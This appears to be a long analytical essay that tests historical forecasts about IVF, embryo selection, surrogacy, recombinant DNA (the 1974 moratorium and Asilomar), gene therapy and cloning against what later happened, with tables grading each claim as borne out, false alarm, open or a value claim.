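Supporters of IVF foresaw much the same things as its critics. Walters's 1979 survey listed ten possible consequences that people on both sides had named. Five are now routine, four have hardly been used outside the laboratory, and ectogenesis (gestation outside the body) has not happened. Fletcher, who favoured IVF, thought most of these consequences would be liberating. Because both sides made the forecasts, their accuracy can't show who was right about IVF.

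### Frozen and discarded embryos

Protesters against a new IVF clinic correctly feared that doctors would fertilise many eggs and throw away the extras. In January 1980 the American columnist Ellen Goodman defended the clinic and called this fear "largely unwarranted", according to First Things' *Ellen Goodman's 1980 IVF Predictions*. Clinics fertilise many eggs at once because collecting them is hard on the woman and most embryos fail. British clinics created about 3.5 million embryos between 1991 and 2012 and discarded about 1.7 million of them.

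American clinics more often keep spare embryos. Snead (2020), a law professor and critic of the industry, reports in *Assisted Reproduction* an estimate of one million frozen embryos in the United States, most of them stored indefinitely. In Britain, Warnock's committee wanted a ten-year limit on storage, partly because couples die, divorce or disagree. Parliament at first set a shorter limit, and in August 1996 British clinics destroyed about 3,300 embryos whose owners had not asked to keep them. The Vatican office wrote in 1987 that spare embryos faced an "absurd fate". A few couples donate theirs to others, and in July 2025 an Ohio woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994.

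### Choosing embryos

Testing embryos was one of Edwards's aims from the start. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces his interest to 1965. By 1968 researchers had determined the sex of rabbit embryos and brought them to term. The 1971 grant application that the Medical Research Council refused listed preventing inherited disease as a core objective. Interest then faded because doctors found it easier to test a fetus during pregnancy.

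British opponents of embryo research did a lot to revive work on embryo testing. In 1985 the politician Enoch Powell came close to getting a ban through Parliament. He abhorred research on embryos but approved of testing them for disease, so scientists argued that the tests would require the research. Powell demanded evidence of projects to develop such tests, and the work picked up from 1986. In April 1990 a London team announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing, five days before the House of Commons voted to allow embryo research. Neither version of the slippery slope argument would lead anyone to expect an attempt to block one step to hasten another.

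By the early 2020s, clinics were testing embryos in roughly half of American IVF cycles, mostly to count chromosomes or detect diseases caused by a single gene. The tests also reveal the embryo's sex. According to Snead, 73% of American clinics offered sex selection by 2018, and 81% of those offered it regardless of the patient's reason.

Warnock's committee worried that choosing a child's sex could have important social effects if it became easy, though it declined to predict them. Sex selection did have such effects in parts of Asia, but parents there used ultrasound and abortion, not IVF. By 2010 China was recording about 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth, compared with a natural figure of about 105. The committee also thought a simple, reliable way to choose sex before fertilisation was likely in the "not too distant future", perhaps as a home kit, but no reliable kit has appeared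 in the 42 years since.

Singer's forecast about desirable traits has begun to come true. Companies now calculate embryos' polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease or tendency toward a trait. By 2025 the American company Orchid charged $2,500 an embryo for sequencing and disease scores, while Nucleus Genomics and Herasight also offered scores for intelligence. Nobody publishes a count of the children selected using these scores.

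The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is roughly

gain = *i* × *σ* × √(*r*² / 2)

Here *σ* is the trait's standard deviation (15 points for IQ), and *r*² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. The formula halves *r*² because siblings differ less than strangers do. *i* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, which is 1.16 for five embryos. If a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × √0.025, or about 2.8 points. If it explains 16%, the gain is about 4.9 points.

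Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing embryos by genetic score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, though the chosen embryo may not implant. They also found that in large families the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

Snead also repeats a forecast from the company Genomic Prediction, reported in 2018, that within five to ten years it would be able to predict IQ to within about 10 points. If that means a typical error of 10 points, the score would have to explain 1 − (10/15)², or 56%, of the variation in IQ. The best scores on sale in 2025 explained less than a fifth.

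Demand for embryo scoring may be larger than its benefit. In a 2023 survey of about 6,800 Americans by Meyer and colleagues, 38% said they would be more likely than not to use it to improve a child's chance of attending a top college, if it were free and safe. Earlier customers showed less interest in a California sperm bank, mentioned by Singer, that advertised Nobel laureates as donors. Only three laureates gave sperm, no child was born from their sperm, and the bank closed in 1999.

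### Surrogacy

Most of Warnock's committee thought the danger of exploitation outweighed the benefits of surrogacy in almost every case. They wanted to make it a crime to run a surrogacy agency, even a charitable one, but two members dissented. In 1985 Parliament banned only commercial agencies and left unpaid arrangements legal. Horsey (2017), in *Warnock Report (1984)*, credits the committee with this law and a later one. British courts now transfer legal parenthood to about 400 couples and individuals a year after surrogate births.

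People disagree about whether paying a woman to carry a child is exploitation in itself. Deception and coercion are easier to check, and both have occurred where a surrogacy trade developed. India had a large trade until it banned commercial surrogacy in 2021, and researchers there met surrogates who could not read their contracts. In 2023 Greek police accused the staff of a clinic in Crete of exploiting migrant women as surrogates and egg donors. Britain has seen nothing on that scale, which suggests that the 1985 law averted some of the harm at home, though it did not stop British couples from hiring surrogates abroad.

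### Did anyone say no?

Goodman ended her 1980 column by urging people to let IVF grow and to stay "ready to say no". Years later, when she supported research on embryonic stem cells, her critic at First Things asked when she would refuse something. She answered, "My lines have changed," and the critic concluded that "we never say no".

That claim is wrong about most countries. Germany accepted IVF but has banned egg donation, surrogacy and embryo research since 1990. Dozens of governments ban cloning, and most of Europe bans choosing a child's sex for social reasons. The claim is more accurate for the United States, where Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos but has done little to regulate clinics.

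Limits have also tended to loosen over time. In 2012 MIT Technology Review reported that Germany and Norway banned egg donation, while France and Italy denied IVF to single women and gay couples. Norway legalised egg donation in 2020, and France opened IVF to single women and lesbian couples in 2021. The German and Italian restrictions were still in force in 2025. Britain's storage limit, ten years in Warnock's plan, rose to 55 years in 2022. Campaigners for these changes often argued from equal treatment, for example that a country that allows sperm donation has no reason to forbid egg donation. This is how the logical version of the slope is supposed to work. But Italy tightened its rules in 2024, when it made surrogacy abroad a crime for its citizens.

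The limit on embryo research is the hardest development to reconcile with Kass's warnings. Because an embryo grows continuously, he doubted that anyone could find a defensible line. Warnock's committee chose 14 days, about when the primitive streak appears. This ridge of cells marks the last point at which an embryo can become identical twins. According to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, a critic in the House of Lords complained that the limit would make experiments legal up to that day.

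The 14-day limit became law in 1990 and is still in force, but for 26 years it barely restricted scientists because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 13 days, then stopped. By 2024 Britain's fertility regulator was proposing to extend the limit to 28 days. The rule has therefore only recently begun to restrict research, and it is too early to say whether it will last.

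Enforcement is also weak. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight to have the embryos ranked.

### Are these steps harms?

More than 80% of Americans think IVF should be legal, according to Lantos's *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"*. When Alabama's highest court ruled in 2024 that frozen embryos were children and clinics stopped work, the state legislature quickly gave the clinics legal immunity. Most people there evidently didn't think IVF had led to the bad outcomes its critics had warned of.

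The Catholic judgement doesn't depend on how many people agree. The Vatican office held that IVF is wrong even when a married couple loses no embryos, because a child should come from the spouses' sexual union. It also held that an embryo has a person's right to life from conception. People who accept this second claim must regard the 1.7 million discarded British embryos as an immense loss of life that critics correctly foresaw, while those who reject it will see little harm. Kass took a middle position. He opposed most experiments on embryos, but compared the loss of unused ones to the many that die naturally after ordinary conception.

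Liberals such as the legal scholar John Robertson answer that having children is so central to a person's life that the state should interfere only to prevent serious harm to others. They can say that opinion changed because people learned, as it did with contraception. Critics see the same change as part of the damage, because people whose moral standards have slipped come to see the lower standards as normal. Opinion polls can't show which explanation is right, so the claim that IVF would degrade society has to be tested against evidence of how people treat one another.

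Kass predicted such damage in the family. He thought family life depended on clarity about who one's parents are, and that donated eggs and surrogacy would erode that clarity. Susan Golombok and colleagues followed 65 British families formed through surrogacy or donated eggs or sperm until the children were 20. In 2023 they reported no difference in psychological adjustment between these children and those in 52 other families. The study was too small to detect a modest harm, but it is evidence against a large one. Parents who told their children about their origins before the age of seven tended to have better relationships with them. The Vatican's milder claim, that donor conception can hinder a child's sense of identity, has more support. Some donor-conceived adults campaigned to learn who their donors were, and Britain ended anonymity for new donors in 2005.

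The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued from a disability-rights perspective that selection lets one trait stand for a whole future person, and that much of the hardship of disability comes from how society treats disabled people. Edwards gave critics like her reason for concern in 1999, when he said it would soon be a "sin" to have a child with a serious genetic disease.

His defenders reply that parents, not governments, would be choosing. That differs from the forced sterilisations of the early twentieth century, but governments still have some say. Since 2008 British law has forbidden parents to choose an embryo with a serious disability, such as some forms of inherited deafness, over one without. Some deaf campaigners objected that Parliament was ranking lives.

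It is less clear whether selection has made life worse for disabled people. Their legal rights grew over the same decades, most notably through the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and the UN disability rights convention of 2006. IVF also accounts for under 3% of American births, so most genetic selection still happens through testing in ordinary pregnancies.

Reassurances are forecasts too, so the table marks them as held or failed.

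| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Kass, 1972 and 1979** | |
| Embryo storage, donation and surrogacy will follow IVF | Borne out |
| The reasons for accepting IVF will also justify the later steps | Borne out in much of the United States; open elsewhere, where some limits have lasted decades |
| The process will end with babies grown in laboratories | Open: no deadline |
| Confused parentage will undermine family life | Open, leaning toward false alarm |
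| **Warnock committee, 1984** | |
| Commercial surrogacy will exploit women | Borne out in some countries; partly averted in Britain |
| Easy choice of sex may have serious social effects | Right for the wrong reasons: ultrasound and abortion caused them |
| A simple and reliable way to choose sex before fertilisation is near | False alarm |
| **Vatican, 1987** | |
| IVF can lead to radical eugenics | Borne out if private selection counts; open if it means a state programme |
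| Donor conception can hinder a child's sense of identity | Open: true of some people, with no sign of general harm |
| IVF is wrong in itself, and an embryo has a person's right to life | Value claim |
| **Singer, 1985** | |
| Parents will choose embryos for desirable traits | Borne out, though the gains are small |
| Free societies will stay free despite genetic technology | Held so far |
| **Goodman, 1980** | |
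| The fear that doctors will discard many embryos is unwarranted | Failed |
| People will be ready to say no | Held in many countries; mostly failed in the United States |

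## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The warning about gene splicing came from the biologists who had just invented it, and they halted some of their own experiments because of it. Most critics of IVF, by contrast, did not work on the technology.

Biologists splice genes by cutting DNA from two sources with the same restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so a piece of toad or virus DNA will join to any other piece cut in the same way. The joined molecule is recombinant DNA. Biologists usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. By the next day the bacterium has billions of descendants, each carrying the foreign gene.

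Researchers usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which biologists understood better than any other organism. Most of the alarm arose because it also lives in the human gut.

### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus DNA would multiply in *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that by June she had purified a suitable plasmid and shown that the bacteria would take it up. When she described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Pollack later described the situation as "pre-Hiroshima", as quoted in Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).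 Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, during most of the controversy that followed.

Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

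Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: (1) giving bacteria drug resistance or toxin genes that such bacteria did not already have, and (2) joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They feared that *E. coli* carrying such genes would spread among people and pass them to other bacteria, and that the virus genes might "possibly increase the incidence of cancer". The eleven signatories, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

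Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science.

### Asilomar

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk.

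| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards known and small | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organism, unlikely to be more harmful than its parent | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Organism might cause disease or disrupt nature | Gloves, filters, low air pressure, weakened bacteria |
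| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria that cannot grow elsewhere |

The scientists agreed not to attempt some experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful. They wrote that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

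The weakened bacteria were the most original precaution. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, urged his colleagues to use strains that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would not matter. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then bred one that needed a chemical the human gut does not supply. According to Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study of what the episode could teach people preparing for risks from AI, the weakened strains turned out to be hardier than their makers had thought.

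Some attendees thought the exercise was misguided. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut infections, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They conceded that they probably had too little experience. In the final vote, four or five people opposed the statement, including Cohen and Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

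The NIH adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines kept the conference's graded levels of laboratory containment, now labelled P1 to P4, and banned several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA. They bound only federally funded scientists, though companies largely followed them.

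### Chargaff's letter

That month Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia University biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, attacked the guidelines in a letter to *Science*. He thought it was foolish to use a microbe that lives in people, and he did not trust crippled strains because he believed they could still swap genes with other bacteria in the gut. He wanted Congress to ban the use of hosts that live in humans and eventually move all the research to one place, such as Fort Detrick, the army's former germ warfare centre in Maryland.

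He argued mainly that the harm would be irreversible. People can stop splitting atoms, he wrote, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He warned that an *E. coli* cell carrying a piece of animal DNA would outlive its maker's grandchildren. He also asked whether anyone had the right to override "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' curiosity. Cohen answered in Time's *Doomsday* (1977) that evolutionary wisdom had also produced bubonic plague, smallpox and cancer.

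Chargaff's letter combines a value claim with a forecast about the new organisms' survival, which biologists could test. He also wrote that "we shall never know" what the organisms had done. If so, no evidence about their effects could ever count for or against him.

### The hearings in Cambridge

When Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing for the day the NIH guidelines came out. In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, testified that infectious organisms might escape and that he would not trust his health to officials who promised there was no danger.

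On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a board of citizens to study the matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports a four-month extension. The board, mostly non-scientists, questioned experts for months, then recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council adopted the recommendations as a city ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance applied to private companies as well as universities, which no federal law did.

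### The experiments on the danger

By 1977 several lines of evidence suggested that the danger was small. The laboratory strain, K-12, came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories for half a century. When volunteers in a British study swallowed it, it did not settle in the gut. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, was so sure of its safety that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign genes would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because causing disease takes many genes working together.

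The safety record was also clean but short. By late 1977 laboratories had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm. By the test used earlier for nuclear accidents, that rules out only a risk above about 1.2% per study. A risk near that level would be far too high for research that might start an epidemic.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, therefore tested the feared event directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Mice are extremely sensitive to it and make antibodies when infected, so blood tests could reveal even a rare infection. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for antibodies. The guidelines treated this as one of the riskiest experiments, so the team had to do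 it under the strictest containment, at Fort Detrick.

In March 1979 they reported that the living bacteria had infected none of the mice. The virus DNA did cause infection when they cut it back out of the plasmid and injected it by itself, so the DNA was intact and had been harmless because it was inside the bacterium. In a parallel experiment they used lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, as the carrier. Lambda carrying two copies of polyoma joined end to end could infect mice by injection, but it was many orders of magnitude less infectious than polyoma itself.

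Critics pointed to the lambda result. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not covered all the risks, since some spliced forms were infectious. The criticism was fair, because one mouse virus in one bacterial strain could not represent every combination. But the experiment was designed to make infection more likely, and the particular event that Berg's committee had feared, a gut bacterium passing on a tumour virus, did not happen.

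### What happened when the rules were loosened

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, before Rowe and Martin had published, and then revised them every few months. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, proposed making the rules voluntary. The NIH kept them compulsory for the researchers it funded, but by then it had exempted most work with K-12.

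If containment had been holding back a real danger, relaxing it should have led to harm. Students now splice genes into *E. coli* on open benches in school classrooms. Drug companies grow thousands of litres of K-12 to make insulin, which has been on sale since 1982 and is used by millions of people. Nobody has traced an outbreak to these bacteria. The most worrying report came in 1986, that several scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris had developed rare cancers. Some of them had worked with spliced genes, but an official inquiry did not find that gene splicing had caused the cancers.

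The warning about tumour viruses in gut bacteria was therefore a false alarm, not a real danger that the precautions averted. This applies only to the experiments that the NIH freed from its restrictions. Laboratories still work on dangerous germs under strict containment, with good reason. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed even many vaccinated mice. Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is still in dispute, and such an accident would bear on the 1974 warning only if someone had engineered the virus.

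The committee was right about the danger of drug resistance but wrong about its cause. Resistant bacteria now kill more than a million people a year, and plasmids carry many of the resistance genes from one species to another, much as the committee imagined. But the genes came from nature, and doctors and farmers spread them by overusing antibiotics. Anderson, who embarrassed the panel at Asilomar, had been warning about farm antibiotics since the 1960s.

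### Should they have known better?

Grace concluded that the dangers were "close to non-existent" and that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known it. She interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church, who was not at Asilomar but entered the field around that time. Baltimore told her that the participants gave little thought to dangers more than five years off, because the experiments already possible kept them busy enough. Berg remembered discussion of distant benefits but not of distant risks. Grace also notes that people could have favoured caution without thinking harm was likely, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause.

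The best evidence against the committee comes from an accidental exposure to SV40. Batches of polio vaccine contained the live virus in the 1950s and early 1960s, and scientists who reviewed the several million recipients at a meeting Berg organised in January 1973 found no change in cancer rates. Anderson could add that the committee consisted of molecular biologists, when the main question, whether K-12 could live in people and spread, was one for specialists in infection.

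Neither point is conclusive. Cancers can take decades to appear, so ten years of vaccine records were only mildly reassuring, and a bacterium that settled in the gut would expose people for much longer than an injection. The trials of K-12 in volunteers were published in 1975, after the letter. Biologists also didn't yet know how often genes move between species in nature, which made splicing look stranger than it was.

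The pause also delayed only a few kinds of experiment, for seven months. If the committee thought there was one chance in 10,000 that unrestricted work would start an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives. The moratorium was reasonable on the evidence of 1974. The strict rules became harder to defend after the Falmouth meeting, but the NIH took another eighteen months to relax them.

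### Delay and trust

The dispute and the rules seriously disrupted some scientists' work in those later years. The Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis moved his gene-cloning work elsewhere because of the Cambridge dispute. In September 1978 another Harvard group, led by Walter Gilbert, went to Porton Down, a British germ warfare laboratory, because it needed P4 conditions to clone the human insulin gene. The trip failed because the samples turned out to contain rat DNA. The same month the Californian company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in *E. coli*. It had built the gene from chemicals, so the strict rules on DNA taken from human cells did not apply, although the bacteria made the same protein.

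Defenders reply that the caution won public trust. Berg told Grace that scientists earned trust by raising the alarm about their own work, and would have lost it if outsiders had raised the alarm instead. But Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations immediately after Asilomar, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. By 1977 some of the signatories were arguing that their fears had been exaggerated and that legislation was unnecessary. Congress never passed a law, perhaps partly because the NIH already had rules.

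The case for trust is stronger in Cambridge. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp recalls that settled rules removed the uncertainty for companies and made the city the right home for Biogen, which he co-founded. David Clem, a councillor at the time, agrees, though he later made his career developing property for biotechnology firms. King still wishes the rules had been stronger. Laboratory safety did improve and the industry did grow, but other cities also became centres of biotechnology without such a hearing, so the hearings can't be the full explanation. Grace's evidence on safety is better. Many molecular biologists had never learned to handle microbes, and Asilomar forced them to learn.

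### The subject the conference left out

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, but one working group added a warning about military uses and called for a treaty against them. The Biological Weapons Convention was already open for signature and came into force a month after the conference. Five Soviet scientists attended, and at the close one told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

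The Soviet government had by then secretly decided to use the new genetics for weapons. It did this work through Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug enterprise, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat's scientists bred plague and tularaemia bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, which was close to the work Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the weapons programme in 1992. In 1997 Russian researchers reported that an anthrax strain carrying genes from a related soil bacterium had killed hamsters given the standard vaccine.

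Nobody is known to have died from an engineered weapon. The worst known Soviet accident, at Sverdlovsk in 1979, released ordinary anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs are still the more promising weapons, and that worry about engineered germs probably distracted people from the natural ones. The working group had identified the danger of engineered weapons, but Asilomar's rules could not govern the most determined effort to misuse the technology.

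In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the programme included weapons. They issued separate appeals rather than a common set of rules. Many supported a call, published two months earlier by 38 scientists, not to create "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in all known life, so the bacteria might escape immune defences. As in 1974, nobody has demonstrated the danger. But no laboratory can yet make such a bacterium, so scientists have more time to study the risk than they did then, and they give up less by waiting.

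| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Berg committee, 1974** | |
| Gut bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes may spread cancer | False alarm |
| Bacteria with new drug resistance may spread from laboratories | Right for the wrong reasons: antibiotic use spread resistance |
| **Asilomar conference, 1975** | |
| Work on the genes of highly dangerous germs needs better containment than laboratories had | Open, leaning toward averted: natural germs have escaped from laboratories |
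| Many of the hazards may prove smaller than feared | Held |
| **Asilomar working group, 1975** | |
| Armed forces may use gene splicing for weapons | Borne out: the Soviet Union developed them, with no known use |
| **Chargaff, 1976** | |
| Escaped *E. coli* with animal genes will survive for generations | False alarm for the laboratory strain |
| Gene splicing will do irreversible harm to nature | Open: no deadline |
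| Nobody has the right to override evolution out of curiosity | Value claim |

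## Altering and cloning human beings

The scientists at Asilomar worried that bacteria with spliced DNA might escape from a laboratory. As that fear faded, religious leaders began to ask what would happen if the research succeeded and doctors used the techniques on people.

Doctors can change genes in two kinds of cell. Somatic cells make up the blood, liver and other tissues, and a patient's children do not inherit changes to them. Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the early embryos that give rise to them, and changes to these pass to descendants. A doctor can treat sickle cell disease by removing cells from a patient's bone marrow, altering them and putting them back. The patient may recover but can still pass the disease gene to a child, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes. Editing a one-cell embryo could remove the gene from the whole family line.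 Cloning does not require changing any genes. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, and the resulting embryo has nearly the same genes as the donor of the body cell.

### The letter to President Carter

On 16 June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an oil-eating bacterium. Four days later, the heads of the country's main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic umbrella bodies warned of "a new era of fundamental danger". They wrote that no government agency was overseeing genetic engineering adequately, and that companies would not put safety before profit unless forced to. They also predicted that some people would want to "correct" society by genetic means, and that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before".

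The government passed the letter to a presidential commission on medical ethics, chaired by the lawyer Morris Abram. The commission soon confirmed the claim about oversight. At least 15 agencies had some role in the field, but none was in charge, and the committee meant to coordinate them had stopped leading. The commission published its full response, *Splicing Life*, in November 1982.

### What "playing God" means

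The commission asked the three religious bodies to appoint scholars who could explain what was wrong with gene splicing. None of the scholars thought it was wrong in itself, and they objected only to particular uses. They described human beings as co-creators with God and said they have a duty to use their powers well. The commission then distinguished the possible meanings of "playing God".

| Possible meaning | The commission's answer |
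|---|---|
| Learning how life works is awesome | This expresses a feeling and is not an objection |
| Scientists are interfering with nature | So do eyeglasses and heart surgery; anyone who thinks gene splicing defies God's purposes must give a reason |
| Scientists are creating new forms of life | Breeders did so when they produced mules and tangelos |
| Someone may create a creature that is partly human | A serious moral question, but beyond foreseeable science |
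| People know too little to foresee the results | The sound core of the complaint, and a claim about consequences |

This was an early official attempt to separate the forecasts in a set of moral warnings from the value claims. The commission also separated uncertainty about whether an event will happen, which science can settle, from two kinds that science cannot settle: whether the event would be good or bad, and whether it would change basic ideas such as what a parent is.

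Some of the dangers it identified were very specific, such as that a new gene might land in the middle of another gene and do more damage than the original defect. The commission also gave a practical argument against altering embryos. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, three in four of their embryos will not have the disease, so doctors would have to test embryos before treating any. But a couple who can test embryos can usually choose a healthy one. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have the disease is 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. Editing is useful mainly to rare couples whose embryos would all be affected, such as two people who both have sickle cell disease.

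The weakness of this approach is that it gives little weight to objections people can't explain. The commission said such feelings deserved attention, but they played almost no part in its analysis.

### The resolution of 1983

Despite the commission's reassurance, about 75 people, most of them religious leaders, signed a resolution in June 1983 against altering the human germline (Hilts 1983, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*). The activist Jeremy Rifkin wrote the resolution. The signers ranged from the television evangelist Jerry Falwell to the liberal Methodist bishop James Armstrong (Time, *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering*). The accompanying letter to Congress called germline engineering "a fundamental threat to the preservation of the human species as we know it" (quoted by the campaign group CGS).

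Rifkin argued that once people began human genetic engineering, there was "really no logical place to stop". If doctors could alter genes to cure diabetes and sickle cell anaemia, he asked, why not short sight, colour blindness and left-handedness?

Some signers evidently didn't accept this. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman told Hilts that curing a known disease would outweigh other considerations, and a spokesman for Falwell's organisation also accepted cures. Alexander Capron, who had run the commission's staff, compared the resolution to "crying fire in a crowded theater". David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 moratorium letter, said it would be many years before anyone could consider such changes. He agreed with the clergy on technical grounds but rejected an absolute ban because it would condemn future children to avoidable suffering.

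Supporters of the research made bad forecasts too. The president of a charity for people with intellectual disabilities said it was already possible to alter the chromosome that causes Down's syndrome. Forty-three years later, no doctor can do this in a patient.

Some later church statements were more cautious. The World Council of Churches (1989) proposed a ban on germline experiments "at the present time", which is easier to defend than a permanent one.

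### Gene therapy in patients

By 1982 two attempts at gene therapy had failed. In the second, a doctor from the University of California treated two patients abroad after his university's review board had refused permission. The NIH took away some of his grants. The first trial with US government approval began in 1990.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999 doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the defective gene. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later. Federal inspectors found that his ammonia level had been too high for him to be treated under the trial's own rules, and that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side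 effects. The laboratory's director held a stake in a company that could profit from the work, the sort of conflict of interest the religious leaders had worried about in 1980.

The commission's specific warning came true in Europe. From 1999, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had been born without a working immune system. Most of the boys gained a working immune system, but in five the carrier virus inserted itself near genes that control cell growth. Those five developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

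Useful treatments took much longer than enthusiasts expected. In 1982 the commission listed sickle cell anaemia among the first targets, because doctors could remove the marrow, treat it and return it. US regulators approved the first gene therapies for the disease in December 2023, 41 years later, for patients aged 12 and older (OPB (2026)). They have also approved gene therapies for spinal muscular atrophy, haemophilia and a form of inherited blindness. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby who had an ammonia disorder related to Gelsinger's, using a gene-editing drug designed for the baby's particular mutation.

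The slippery slope Rifkin warned of has not appeared in this kind of medicine. All the approved therapies treat disease. The closest match to his examples is a series of small trials for people born with almost no colour vision, who also see very poorly.

### Dolly and the argument from repugnance

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. The commission had written in 1982 that the technology to clone a human "does not—and may never—exist". President Clinton gave a new commission 90 days to report on the ethics of cloning.

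The law professor Orentlicher (1999), in *The Misperception That Bioethics and the Law Lag Behind Advances in Biotechnology*, thought the new commission could have reused the arguments from the old debate. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had argued for human cloning in 1966. In 1970 Paul Ramsey, the theologian who also opposed IVF, objected that it would expose children to unknown medical risks, burden them with expectations about how they should turn out, and lead parents to see them as products. Critics made the same points 27 years later, after Dolly the sheep was cloned from an adult, which many biologists had thought impossible in mammals.

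Clinton's commission recommended a temporary legal ban, mainly because cloning was not safe. Leon Kass thought this missed the point. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (The New Republic, June 1997), he noted that most people recoil from cloning a human being. Most also recoil from incest between a father and his adult daughter, or from eating human flesh, even when everyone has consented and nobody is hurt. Kass argued that people's inability to fully explain these reactions doesn't discredit them, and that in such cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words.

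Leon Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. He also argued that cloning would confuse a child's identity and place in the family, and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture.

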